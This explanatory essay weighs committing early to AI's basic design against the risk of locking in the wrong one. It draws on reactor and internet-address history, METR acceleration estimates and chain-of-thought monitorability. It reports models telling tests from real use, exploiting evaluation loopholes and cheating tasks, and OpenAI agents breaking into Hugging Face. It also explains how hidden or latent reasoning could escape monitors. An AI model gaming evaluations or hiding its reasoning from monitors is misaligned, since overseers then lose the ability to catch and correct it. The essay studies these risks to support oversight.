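# The case for settling AI's basic design early, and the case against committing too soon

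## The argument for acting early, and its four premises

The basic design of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) includes the structure of the system, how developers train it, and the institutions and infrastructure that people build around it. Many researchers argue that developers and governments should settle these choices soon, because changes that are easy today may become difficult or impossible once AI systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. Others answer that nobody yet knows enough to choose well, and that acting too soon could commit the field to the wrong design.

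"Acting early" in this debate can mean that researchers start work early, that developers commit to a design early, or that governments and companies slow development so that they can choose later. An argument that justifies starting research early may not justify committing to a design.

### What people would be choosing

A system's structure is the arrangement of computing steps inside it. Since 2017, nearly all leading language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have used a type of neural network called the transformer. The training recipe covers what a model learns from and what its developers reward. It starts with pretraining, a large stage on general text, and continues with post-training, the later stages that shape behaviour. Leaving a dangerous subject out of the pretraining text, for example, is a choice about the recipe.

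Institutions and infrastructure lie outside the system. One example is where the specialised chips that run AI are located. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres now hold the vast majority of AI chips by performance, which would make the chips easier to track. He expects the chips to spread unless somebody intervenes.

Early choices can constrain later ones weakly or strongly. Under path dependence, the weaker condition, they make some later choices easier and others harder. Under lock-in, nobody can reverse an earlier choice, or reversing it would require sacrifices that nobody will accept. Railway gauges are an example. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls that Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a contest between rival track widths. In the United States, a single gauge replaced more than twenty incompatible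 ones, largely because the Union won the Civil War. Jedlička notes that technical merit often matters less in such cases than coordination, sunk costs and organisational routine.

The line between the two conditions is blurry. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on the long-run future, points out that a society can be locked in even if its rulers could change course, because they never will. The essay favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which lock-in happens when uncertainty about how some feature will turn out in the long run falls sharply. A feature can therefore keep changing after lock-in, as long as the range of possible outcomes has narrowed.

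Three more terms recur. A window is the period in which a choice is still open and the people who want to influence it can do so. Both conditions are needed because a researcher outside the leading companies, for example, may have no way to affect a choice that is still technically open. Control is people's ability to see what an AI system is doing and to correct or stop it. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until people know more.

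### From a closing window to a commitment

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gives a detailed version of the case for acting early. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided to. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Inspectors enforcing a limit on large training runs therefore have a manageable number of sites to watch. Once a dangerous model exists, they would have to watch small clusters as well, and a state could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year according to estimates Barnett cites, so a fixed limit on training protects less over time.

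Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option of restraint. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse, and four as reversible. The first group includes continued algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The ratings are his own judgements and are not based on measurements. He argues for acting well before it seems necessary because he thinks people may be unable to tell when they reach the point of no return.

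His conclusion, though, is only that governments should pay a small cost now to keep an option. He names no design for AI that anyone should adopt. The stronger conclusion, that people should commit to a basic design now, takes four premises:

1. The choice is open now.
2. It will be harder to change later.
3. People know enough now to choose well.
4. Control will not catch up in time by itself.

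The conclusion depends on all four premises. If the choice is no longer open, a commitment changes nothing. If changing the design later would be no harder than changing it now, developers should wait, since they will know more by then. If nobody knows enough to choose well, an early commitment may fix a bad design in place, and the second premise makes this worse because the mistake would be hard to undo. If control will keep pace with capability without special effort, people can contain the faults of a mediocre design as they appear.

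Starting research requires assuming much less. A laboratory that begins studying rival designs or better methods of control today has to believe the fourth premise, and also that some research needs calendar time that more money and staff can't replace later. It doesn't have to believe that people already know enough, because people usually do research to learn what they don't know.

The case for slowing development in order to choose later relies on the first, second and fourth premises, and again does not need the third. Here the second premise must be that change gets harder as capability and dependence grow, not merely as the years pass, because otherwise a slower pace would gain nothing. In practice, a state that slows alone also risks falling behind its rivals, and Barnett concludes that almost any sustained restraint implies international verification.

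So everything specific to early commitment depends on the third premise, that we know enough. The best-known theory of how societies steer technology gives reasons to doubt that premise.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. He argued that people can still change a technology early in its life, but cannot yet foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

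Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered the car's design and use, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard. Collingridge blamed interdependence, meaning that other technologies grow up around the first one and people must change them too in order to change it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, lists technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as requirements for late control.

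Collingridge's view implies that the first and third premises are seldom both true, because by the time people have the knowledge they need to choose, the choice has largely closed. Anyone who wants to commit to an AI design now therefore has to argue that AI is an exception.

Croy leaves some room for that, arguing that knowledge comes in degrees and that few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than earlier generations had forecast those of the first petrol cars, because they had decades of driving to learn from. An advocate of early commitment could similarly argue that developers' years of experience with language models give them some basis for predicting how a successor design would turn out. But it is hard to know how far that experience applies to systems more capable than their overseers.

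Collingridge himself advised people to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep their future options open, which is quite different from committing early. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his thinking, which included advice on making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, managing entrenchment and reducing the dogmatism of experts.

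Croy stresses that flexibility costs money, and that early in a technology's development nobody can estimate how much of it is worth paying for. Under complete ignorance, there is no reason to prefer a flexible design to any other. When a problem is urgent, moving fast on a less flexible path can be more reasonable. Croy would have developers pursue a varied set of designs and make sure that some of them are easy to correct. This is a claim about option value, and it is more defensible than a general rule in favour of flexibility.

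The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in AI policy as an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. One of its findings also suggests that AI differs from the motor car, where time at least brought knowledge. The report says that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. If this gets worse, people will learn less by waiting than they used to. That weakens the case for waiting, but people still lack the knowledge they would need to commit today.

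### Foundational imprints

In August 2026 Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, proposed a term relevant to the second premise. He uses "foundational imprints" for early technical and governance choices that leave durable traces in the behaviour of later models and in how people deploy them. His examples include the choice of training text, the procedures companies use to align a model with their intentions, the ranking of instructions that determines whose orders a model follows first, and the decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or keep them behind a company's own service.

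The evidence for the idea is only suggestive. Jedlička cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests, in keeping with China's binding content rules. This makes it plausible that a governance choice shapes the model trained under it. The argument for acting early also requires that effect to persist in models that other people train later with other methods, and Jedlička says only that such differences "may be transmitted to successor systems". He has described a form of path dependence, but experiments are needed to determine whether any such effect amounts to lock-in.

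His paper as a whole also weighs against early closure. Jedlička wrote it to challenge scenarios in which AI develops along a single track without society intervening. He expects protest, regulation and conflict to make AI's development branch and sometimes reverse. If he is right, politics could reopen some choices that engineers regard as settled.

### Why the argument has become urgent

The future of a technology can look open for a long time and then settle quickly. Forethought's essay compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. The essay assumes that people will probably build artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks) within the lifetime of people alive today, and that an explosion of new technology will follow. If so, the speed of AI progress largely determines how long people have to influence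 the future before it settles. Several new estimates of that speed appeared in November 2026, after a year of hacking incidents involving AI agents and a public call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for laboratories to slow down.

The most familiar measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6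 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year.

The trend comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. METR's update added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a basic design for AI also calls for judgement, so these results give some reason to doubt that AI systems will soon make that choice well for people.

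A second estimate concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed how uncertain that share is. People still direct the research and use the models mainly as assistants.

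After allowing for wider uncertainty, METR put the true acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the baseline period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot verify much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

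Anthropic's own figures vary widely. Infobae reports that the company put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its technical document for Haiku 5.5, while employees in informal polls put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, since speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much. He defended the redactions by saying the details could help other developers go faster.

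Some readers were alarmed by METR's findings. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help, less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), however, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

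In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) replies that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark, while real research is messier. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes far shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. In OpenAI's own work, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted, and the gap is widening. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR examined, so his evidence does not directly contradict METR's estimate. But it does make it risky to use a benchmark curve to predict when the window will close.

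Even on the fastest timeline, speed does not favour commitment over the alternatives, because it shortens both the time left to act and the time people have to learn enough to choose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers the case in which general intelligence arrives in the late 2020s, when people may have to make the largest decisions before they have answered the main technical questions. It recommends preparing now for several scenarios, which is very different from picking one design.

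### Where the premises meet the evidence

Nine cases bear on the four premises. Power reactors and internet addresses are older technologies that kept their early designs, and they help show how hard a later change can become. The transformer case addresses whether the structure of AI systems is still open to choice, and how much control people would lose if models stopped reasoning in human-readable text. Work on the dispositions that models acquire in pretraining tests whether early training has effects that later training cannot remove. Institutions run by AI are a test of the most extreme form of the second premise, because they might keep their first design indefinitely.

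Safety research begun before the relevant systems existed is evidence of how much people can learn in advance. Two deadlines that laboratories set for 2027 bear on whether control is likely to arrive in time, and programmes to build AI that is safe by design bear on whether anyone yet has a design worth committing to. The Manhattan Project, which pursued several technical routes at once, is an example of what people can do under a deadline when they do not know which route will work. Proposals from 2026 to slow development, or to prepare without committing, raise the question of whether people can get most of the benefit of acting early without relying on the third premise.

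## Early designs that stayed: power reactors and internet addresses

The second premise, that a basic design becomes harder to change later, is easiest to test on technologies long past their early years, such as nuclear power reactors and internet addresses. In both cases, engineers quickly chose a design for a limited purpose, and its use then spread far beyond that purpose.

### How light water came to dominate

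A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from its fuel. Most types also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. In the early 1950s, engineers were also working on graphite and heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) as moderators, and on gas and liquid sodium as coolants. Today more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors.

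The standard account of how this happened is the economist Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Cowan attributes it mainly to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for its submarines and developed it heavily. When a civilian market appeared, light water was already far ahead in development, and it became entrenched before its rivals were ready to compete.

Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the Navy's programme, wanted a working submarine reactor as soon as possible. A water-cooled reactor could be compact, and engineers already understood how water behaves under heat and pressure. Rickover hedged by having two designs built. Westinghouse built a water-cooled reactor for the submarine *Nautilus*, which first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, and General Electric built a sodium-cooled one for the *Seawolf*. Sodium reacts violently with water, and the *Seawolf*'s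 steam system leaked. The Navy later replaced the submarine's reactor with a water-cooled one. Light water therefore beat a real competitor, but as a way to power submarines. An electricity company wants cheap power over several decades and has much less need for a small reactor.

The move ashore was also hurried. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, Britain began building its Calder Hall power station, and President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with the world. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran both the US weapons and civilian nuclear programmes, wanted a civilian plant to show. The quickest way to get one was to adapt a reactor that Rickover's team had been designing for an aircraft carrier. The plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity in December 1957.

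In 1954 the AEC, which had not formally chosen a reactor design, started a five-year programme to build experimental reactors of five types. But only light water had the Navy's engineers, suppliers and operating experience behind it. The United States could also supply the enriched uranium that light-water reactors need because ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons. It already had large enrichment plants, which it had built for weapons. Britain, France and Canada at first had no comparable supply, so they developed graphite or heavy-water reactors that could run on natural uranium.

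Public money then widened light water's lead. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the AEC's research took about 20% of federal research spending just after the war and about 10% by the early 1960s. Power reactors accounted for around 40% of the AEC's share. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited what reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. The Department of Energy calls the value of that protection highly uncertain, but estimates that through 2005 it was worth at least as much as everything the AEC spent on civilian reactor research between 1954 and 1972. The act did not favour any type of reactor, but most of the benefit went to light water because that was what companies could buy.

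The manufacturers added a subsidy of their own. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey at a fixed price, which meant it would bear any cost overrun. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on such terms over the next few years and lost heavily on them. Other electricity companies concluded from the low prices that nuclear power had become cheap, and in 1966 and 1967 they ordered about fifty more reactors, this time bearing the risk of overruns themselves. Some of these reactors had more than three times the output of any light-water reactor then running in the United States. In the following years, the AEC and its critics argued over whether the emergency cooling systems would work in reactors that large.

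At every stage the people in charge were in a hurry, which favoured the design closest to being ready. The Navy wanted a submarine, the AEC wanted a plant to show the world, and the manufacturers wanted to secure a market before their competitors did. None of them had to decide that light water was the best long-term basis for civilian power. Urgency need not produce this result, since the Manhattan Project responded to it by pursuing rival routes at once. But the reactor history is a warning to anyone who argues that a short deadline calls for an early choice of design, because such a deadline gives the most developed design an advantage that has little to do with its long-run merits.

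Cowan reports that light water was widely thought inferior to other technologies, and its rivals did have some advantages. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, and operators can refuel the Canadian type without shutting it down. Gas-cooled graphite reactors run hotter, which makes them more efficient, and the mass of graphite warms slowly if cooling fails, which gives operators more time to respond. But far fewer of these reactors were built, so nobody knows what they would have cost after similar experience. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors ran years late and far over budget. Canada's heavy-water design has done better and is still operating in several countries, which shows that at least one rival was viable.

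The outcome is also less final than the word "lock-in" suggests. China has connected a new type of gas-cooled reactor to its grid, and in 2024 the American company TerraPower began work on the site of a sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming. Reactors may prove to be a case of very strong path dependence, in which the alternatives were delayed for half a century until someone was willing to pay for them.

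### Arthur's model of increasing returns

Cowan used the reactor history to illustrate a theory that the economist W. Brian Arthur set out most fully in the 1989 paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because suppliers learn to build it more cheaply or because other firms make equipment that fits it, as chipmakers now do for the transformer.

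Suppose there are two designs, A and B, and two equally large groups of adopters. Members of the first group value A at 10 and B at 8, and members of the second value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who comes later. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever design is worth more to them at that moment.

At first everyone follows their own taste, but this changes if A gets far enough ahead. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, a newcomer from the second group gets 8 + 0.1*a* from A and 10 + 0.1*b* from B. The newcomer prefers A when 0.1(*a* − *b*) is greater than 2, that is, when A leads by more than 20 adopters.

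| Earlier adopters of A | Earlier adopters of B | Value of A to the second group | Value of B to the second group | Their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | B |
| 55 | 45 | 13.5 | 14.5 | B |
| 60 | 40 | 14.0 | 14.0 | Either |
| 61 | 40 | 14.1 | 14.0 | A |
| 140 | 40 | 22.0 | 14.0 | A |

Once A's lead passes 20, the second group chooses A as well. The first group already prefers A, so every later adopter adds to the lead and B never catches up. The same happens in reverse if B gets far enough ahead.

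Until one design leads by 21 adopters, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. One design is certain to reach that lead eventually, and on average it takes 21 × 21 = 441 adopters. (This assumes that people who value both designs equally stick with their original favourite.) A market that settled after exactly 441 would have split 231 to 210. The leading design would go on to take every later adopter, but it would have just over 52% of the market at that moment, and an observer would probably think the choice was still open.

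The model also shows how much a head start matters. Suppose a navy buys the first ten units of A for its own reasons. A then needs a net gain of 11 units to win, while B needs 31, so A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 31/42, or about 74%. If the navy buys 21 units, A wins before any civilian adopter has chosen.

In this example neither design is better overall, so the outcome is arbitrary but does limited harm. The harm is greater if everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 8, but each adopter adds 0.1 to A's value and 0.3 to B's. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after them. After 100 adopters A is worth 20, but B would be worth 38 if the same 100 people had chosen it. Nobody has a reason to switch alone, because B with no adopters is still worth only 8. Arthur used a similar example to show that people who each choose sensibly can end up with the design that has less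 potential.

The model is useful for the second premise because it shows what makes a design harder to change. When A is ahead by 50 adopters, a member of the second group who picks B anyway gives up 3 units of value. When A is ahead by 200, the loss is 18 units. The loss grows with the number of adopters and does not depend on calendar time. The case for slowing development depends on this version of the second premise.

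The model depends on strong assumptions, though. Returns have to keep growing until they outweigh people's differences in taste. If adoption could never add more than 1.5 to a design's value, it could not close the gap of 2, and both designs would survive. The basic model also assumes that no one owns a design, pays others to adopt it, or organises a group to switch together.

### How often inferior designs get stuck

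Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two American economists, based their criticism on those last omissions. If B would be worth far more than A once enough people used it, someone can profit by arranging the switch. The owner of B can sell it below cost at first, rent it out, or sign up large customers together. General Electric's losses at Oyster Creek were an investment of this kind, although in the design that was already ahead.

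Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the theory's best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. Many writers had claimed that QWERTY survived only because typists had already learned it, and that August Dvorak's rival layout was much faster. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) traced the evidence for the Dvorak layout's superiority largely to a badly designed wartime Navy study in which Dvorak himself had probably been involved. In a later, more careful test for the US government, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did no better than those who got extra practice on QWERTY.

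Liebowitz and Margolis's 1995 paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separates three situations that other writers had lumped together. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, because the alternatives were about as good. In the second, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. In the third, which is the serious charge against markets, people stayed with an inferior design when they could have known it was inferior and had an affordable way to avoid it. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that proven cases of the third are very rare.

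The reactor history probably does not meet their test. To meet it, someone would have to show that the AEC or the electricity companies had good evidence for a better design and a practical way to get it built. Cowan instead argues that the early orders determined which design people learned most about. The reactor case is better described as a choice that people may have reason to regret.

This criticism weakens the argument about AI less than it first appears to. The second premise can be true of a good design, or of a bad one that nobody could have recognised as bad in time, as in Collingridge's dilemma. However, people who cite QWERTY or light-water reactors as warnings often infer that a design was a mistake from the fact that it has lasted, and the criticism does weaken that inference.

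The market remedy also works only when whoever arranges the switch can collect enough of the benefit. If a safer reactor mainly benefits people who live downwind, its manufacturer cannot easily charge them for it, and a law that limits liability for accidents further reduces the incentive to build it. AI safety has the same problem to the extent that AI failures hurt people who are not customers. An unsafe design could therefore stay in use longer than it should, even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about keyboards.

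### Thirty years of moving to longer addresses

The internet's address system is a clearer test, because almost nobody disputes what was wrong with the original. Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet carries the numerical address of its destination. In Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4), the address is 32 binary digits long. That allows 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses, fewer than the number of people alive today.

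Vint Cerf, who ran the internet project at the Pentagon's research agency in 1977, later recalled that engineers had argued for a year over whether internet addresses should be 32 bits, 128 bits or variable in length. He ended the argument by picking 32, which was plenty for an experiment, and expected to design a production version if the experiment worked. It did, people began relying on it, and the experimental address length stayed in use.

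Changing the network's basic rules was still manageable at that stage. The operators of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, scheduled the switch from the previous protocol to the new one for a single day, 1 January 1983. The network had a few hundred computers, and the one agency that paid for it could cut off those who did not comply. Even so, some sites needed months more to finish.

By the early 1990s engineers could see that the addresses would run out. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes the internet's technical standards, published a replacement, IPv6, in December 1995. Its addresses are 128 binary digits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. By then the internet had several million computers and no single owner who could set a date for the change.

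IPv6 was also hard to adopt because a computer with only an IPv6 address cannot exchange packets directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Early adopters had to run both systems or pay for equipment that translated between them, yet they could reach almost nobody new. This is a severe form of Arthur's problem, since the value of IPv6 to the next adopter depended on how many others had already moved, and at first hardly anyone had.

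Meanwhile, engineers found ways to make the old addresses last. The most important was network address translation, which lets a household or company share one public address. It makes it harder for two devices to connect directly, but it was cheap, and each network could install it without waiting for anyone else. The central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011. Companies then bought addresses from one another, and that same year Microsoft paid the bankrupt telecoms firm Nortel $7.5 million for about 667,000 of them.

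Google's published figures show that less than 1% of its users reached it over IPv6 in June 2012, when large websites and network operators switched IPv6 on permanently in a coordinated launch. By 2025 the share was a little under half. It is above 70% in France, Germany and India but still small in many other countries. India's share is high in large part because of Reliance Jio, a mobile operator that opened in 2016 and used IPv6 from the start. Jio had no old network to convert, so it avoided much of the cost that held others back.

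These figures support the second premise. The 1983 change took one scheduled date and some months of tidying up, but the next one was still half finished thirty years after engineers had agreed on it. The figures also count against a strong version of the premise, because the second change is happening. People did not have to shut down the old system, and new networks could skip it.

Ignorance also explains much less of the delay here than we would expect from Collingridge's dilemma. Engineers knew about the fault and had written a solution when the internet was still a tiny fraction of its present size. They lacked a way to make millions of independent owners pay for a change whose benefits would mostly come later and go to others. Better foresight about AI would not solve this kind of problem unless somebody could coordinate the change.

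A shortage of internet addresses is a mild fault, and people could live with workarounds for decades. Correcting a dangerous AI design over thirty years would be of little use, and may in practice be no better than never correcting it, because AI's capabilities change within months.

### The claim that 75% of safety decisions come early

Internet security is a harsher example. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) points out that many early internet protocols had no built-in security, and argues that the internet remains far less secure than it could have been. For example, the protocol that networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach originally had no way to check those announcements. In 2008, an operator trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally diverted much of the site's worldwide traffic. Network operators are still adding the missing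 checks.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the internet to introduce a more general claim, that about 75% of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. They attribute this estimate to a report for the US Department of Defense "aggregating findings from the development of multiple technologies". If the figure came from measurement and held across technologies, it would strongly support acting early on AI.

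The cited report, *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition* (F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, 1984), is about how the military buys aircraft. That is a much narrower base of evidence than "multiple technologies" suggests, and aircraft procurement has a fixed order of stages that AI development lacks.

The number also varies between citations. *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) cites the same report for 80%. The difference is small, but a count of actual decisions would not normally yield two figures. Such a count would also need rules for what counts as one decision, which decisions are critical to safety, and when the early period ends, and neither of the later works gives any. The figure is best read as a rule of thumb among safety engineers. It is reasonable evidence that experienced people think early choices matter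 a great deal, but it gives little support for 75% in particular.

Even a solid figure would measure something different from what the second premise claims. Fleming and Leveson divide a system's life into concept, requirements, design, building and operation, and argue for analysing hazards at the concept stage. "Early" therefore means early in the life of one system, such as a new aircraft, rather than early in the history of aviation. An AI developer starts a new model every few months and could in principle make the early decisions afresh each time. Whether it can do so in practice depends on how much each model inherits from the last, which a percentage taken from aircraft procurement doesn't measure.

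The engineering reasoning behind the figure is stronger than the figure itself. When safety specialists join a project late, cheap solutions are often no longer available. On a launch vehicle, they may have to add backup systems or demand far sturdier parts than originally planned, which reduces performance. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that it is sometimes infeasible to add a safety feature late, so developers deploy without it. They therefore recommend starting safety research now, so that better methods are ready when developers make their choices.

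## The transformer and its readable reasoning

Like the light-water reactor, the transformer became dominant partly because of circumstances that had little to do with its long-run merits. But it also has a safety advantage that many researchers fear losing. When a transformer works through a hard enough problem, it has to write down some of its reasoning, and people can read it. Developers are now deciding whether to keep that property.

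### Why the transformer has lasted

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the computers and software of their day, not because they are better than their rivals. Neural networks were one of her main examples. Researchers had worked out the basic method for training them by the 1980s, but the processors of the time handled it badly. The field took off only after researchers began using graphics chips designed for video games.

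The transformer, which a team at Google introduced in 2017, suits those chips unusually well. Earlier language networks mostly read text one word at a time and carried an internal state from each word to the next, so every step had to wait for the one before. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, and graphics chips are good at doing many calculations in parallel. Chipmakers and programmers have since tuned their products for transformers, so the design benefits from the increasing returns in Arthur's model. Hooker warned that as hardware becomes more specialised, ideas that don't fit it become more expensive to try. Her essay doesn't establish how much of the transformer's success comes from the chips and how much from merit. No rival has had comparable investment.

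By late 2026, the best-known alternatives to the transformer modified it more than they replaced it. Hybrid designs replace some of the layers that draw directly on all earlier words with layers that keep a running summary of them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, uses summary layers called Gated DeltaNets. Looped models run the same layers several times before producing each word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found few families of open looped models to test. Most were small, and few were good at reasoning.

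Text diffusion models start with a block of random words and revise the whole block repeatedly until it makes sense. In 2026, Google DeepMind released one called DiffusionGemma, which it adapted from Gemma 4, an ordinary transformer. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes most current frontier systems as models that write one piece of text after another and reason in ordinary language. Companies keep the details of their best models secret, so outsiders can't say exactly how many have changed their design.

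### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, it passes long lists of numbers through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers in turn. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Specter Of Neuralese* says modern frontier models have around 100 layers.

Each layer can also use what the model computed for earlier tokens, but only from lower in the stack. Information can therefore move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but it can't travel from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The one exception is the token the model picks at the end of each pass, which goes in at the bottom at the start of the next.

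Suppose a problem needs 300 layers' worth of steps, each depending on the last. A model with 100 layers needs at least three passes to solve it, and has to carry its intermediate results from one pass to the next as text. This text is called the chain of thought. Researchers found in the early 2020s that prompting models to write it improved their answers, and from 2024 developers trained models to write it at length. As Astral Codex Ten points out, developers did this to make models more capable, and the safety benefit was a coincidence.

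The structure of the transformer explains why some information has to pass through text, but not why people can understand that text. A model could in principle use words to mean something different from what people mean by them. Models mostly don't, because in pretraining they learn to predict human writing and so pick up human usage. A developer who wants to keep reasoning readable therefore has to protect both the transformer's structure and the effects of the training recipe.

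### A "fragile opportunity"

In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which called this property a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They wanted developers to use automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer can block the action or investigate it.

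If training rewards only the final answer, a model has no direct incentive to make its chain of thought look good. This is partly why the chain of thought is informative, since it can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" first. Developers have also used chains of thought to find early signs of unwanted goals, and to notice when a model's test score came from a bug or from remembering the answers.

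In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. This is the company's own judgement, but it shows that OpenAI regards reading a model's reasoning as a practical safeguard.

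Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might write down its reasoning. It may be unable to do the task otherwise, or it may simply tend to. Only the inability follows from the transformer's structure. Training alone could remove the tendency, and Korbak and colleagues could not tell how much monitoring's success so far depended on it.

Several changes to training could make chains of thought less informative. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct results, and with enough of this training, their reasoning may drift away from plain English. Developers may also reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, which could train the model to write something other than the reasoning it used to reach its answer. Even training that scores only final answers can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

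A new architecture could have a more abrupt effect. Researchers have built experimental models that do latent reasoning, carrying their reasoning forward in internal numbers without writing it out. Such a model might not need to put any of its thinking into words.

Korbak and colleagues did not ask for a ban on these designs, but recommended that developers measure how informative their models' chains of thought are, publish the results, and consider them when choosing what to train and release. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training, or decide whether a new architecture was worth the loss of readability.

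### Measuring how much reasoning can go unread

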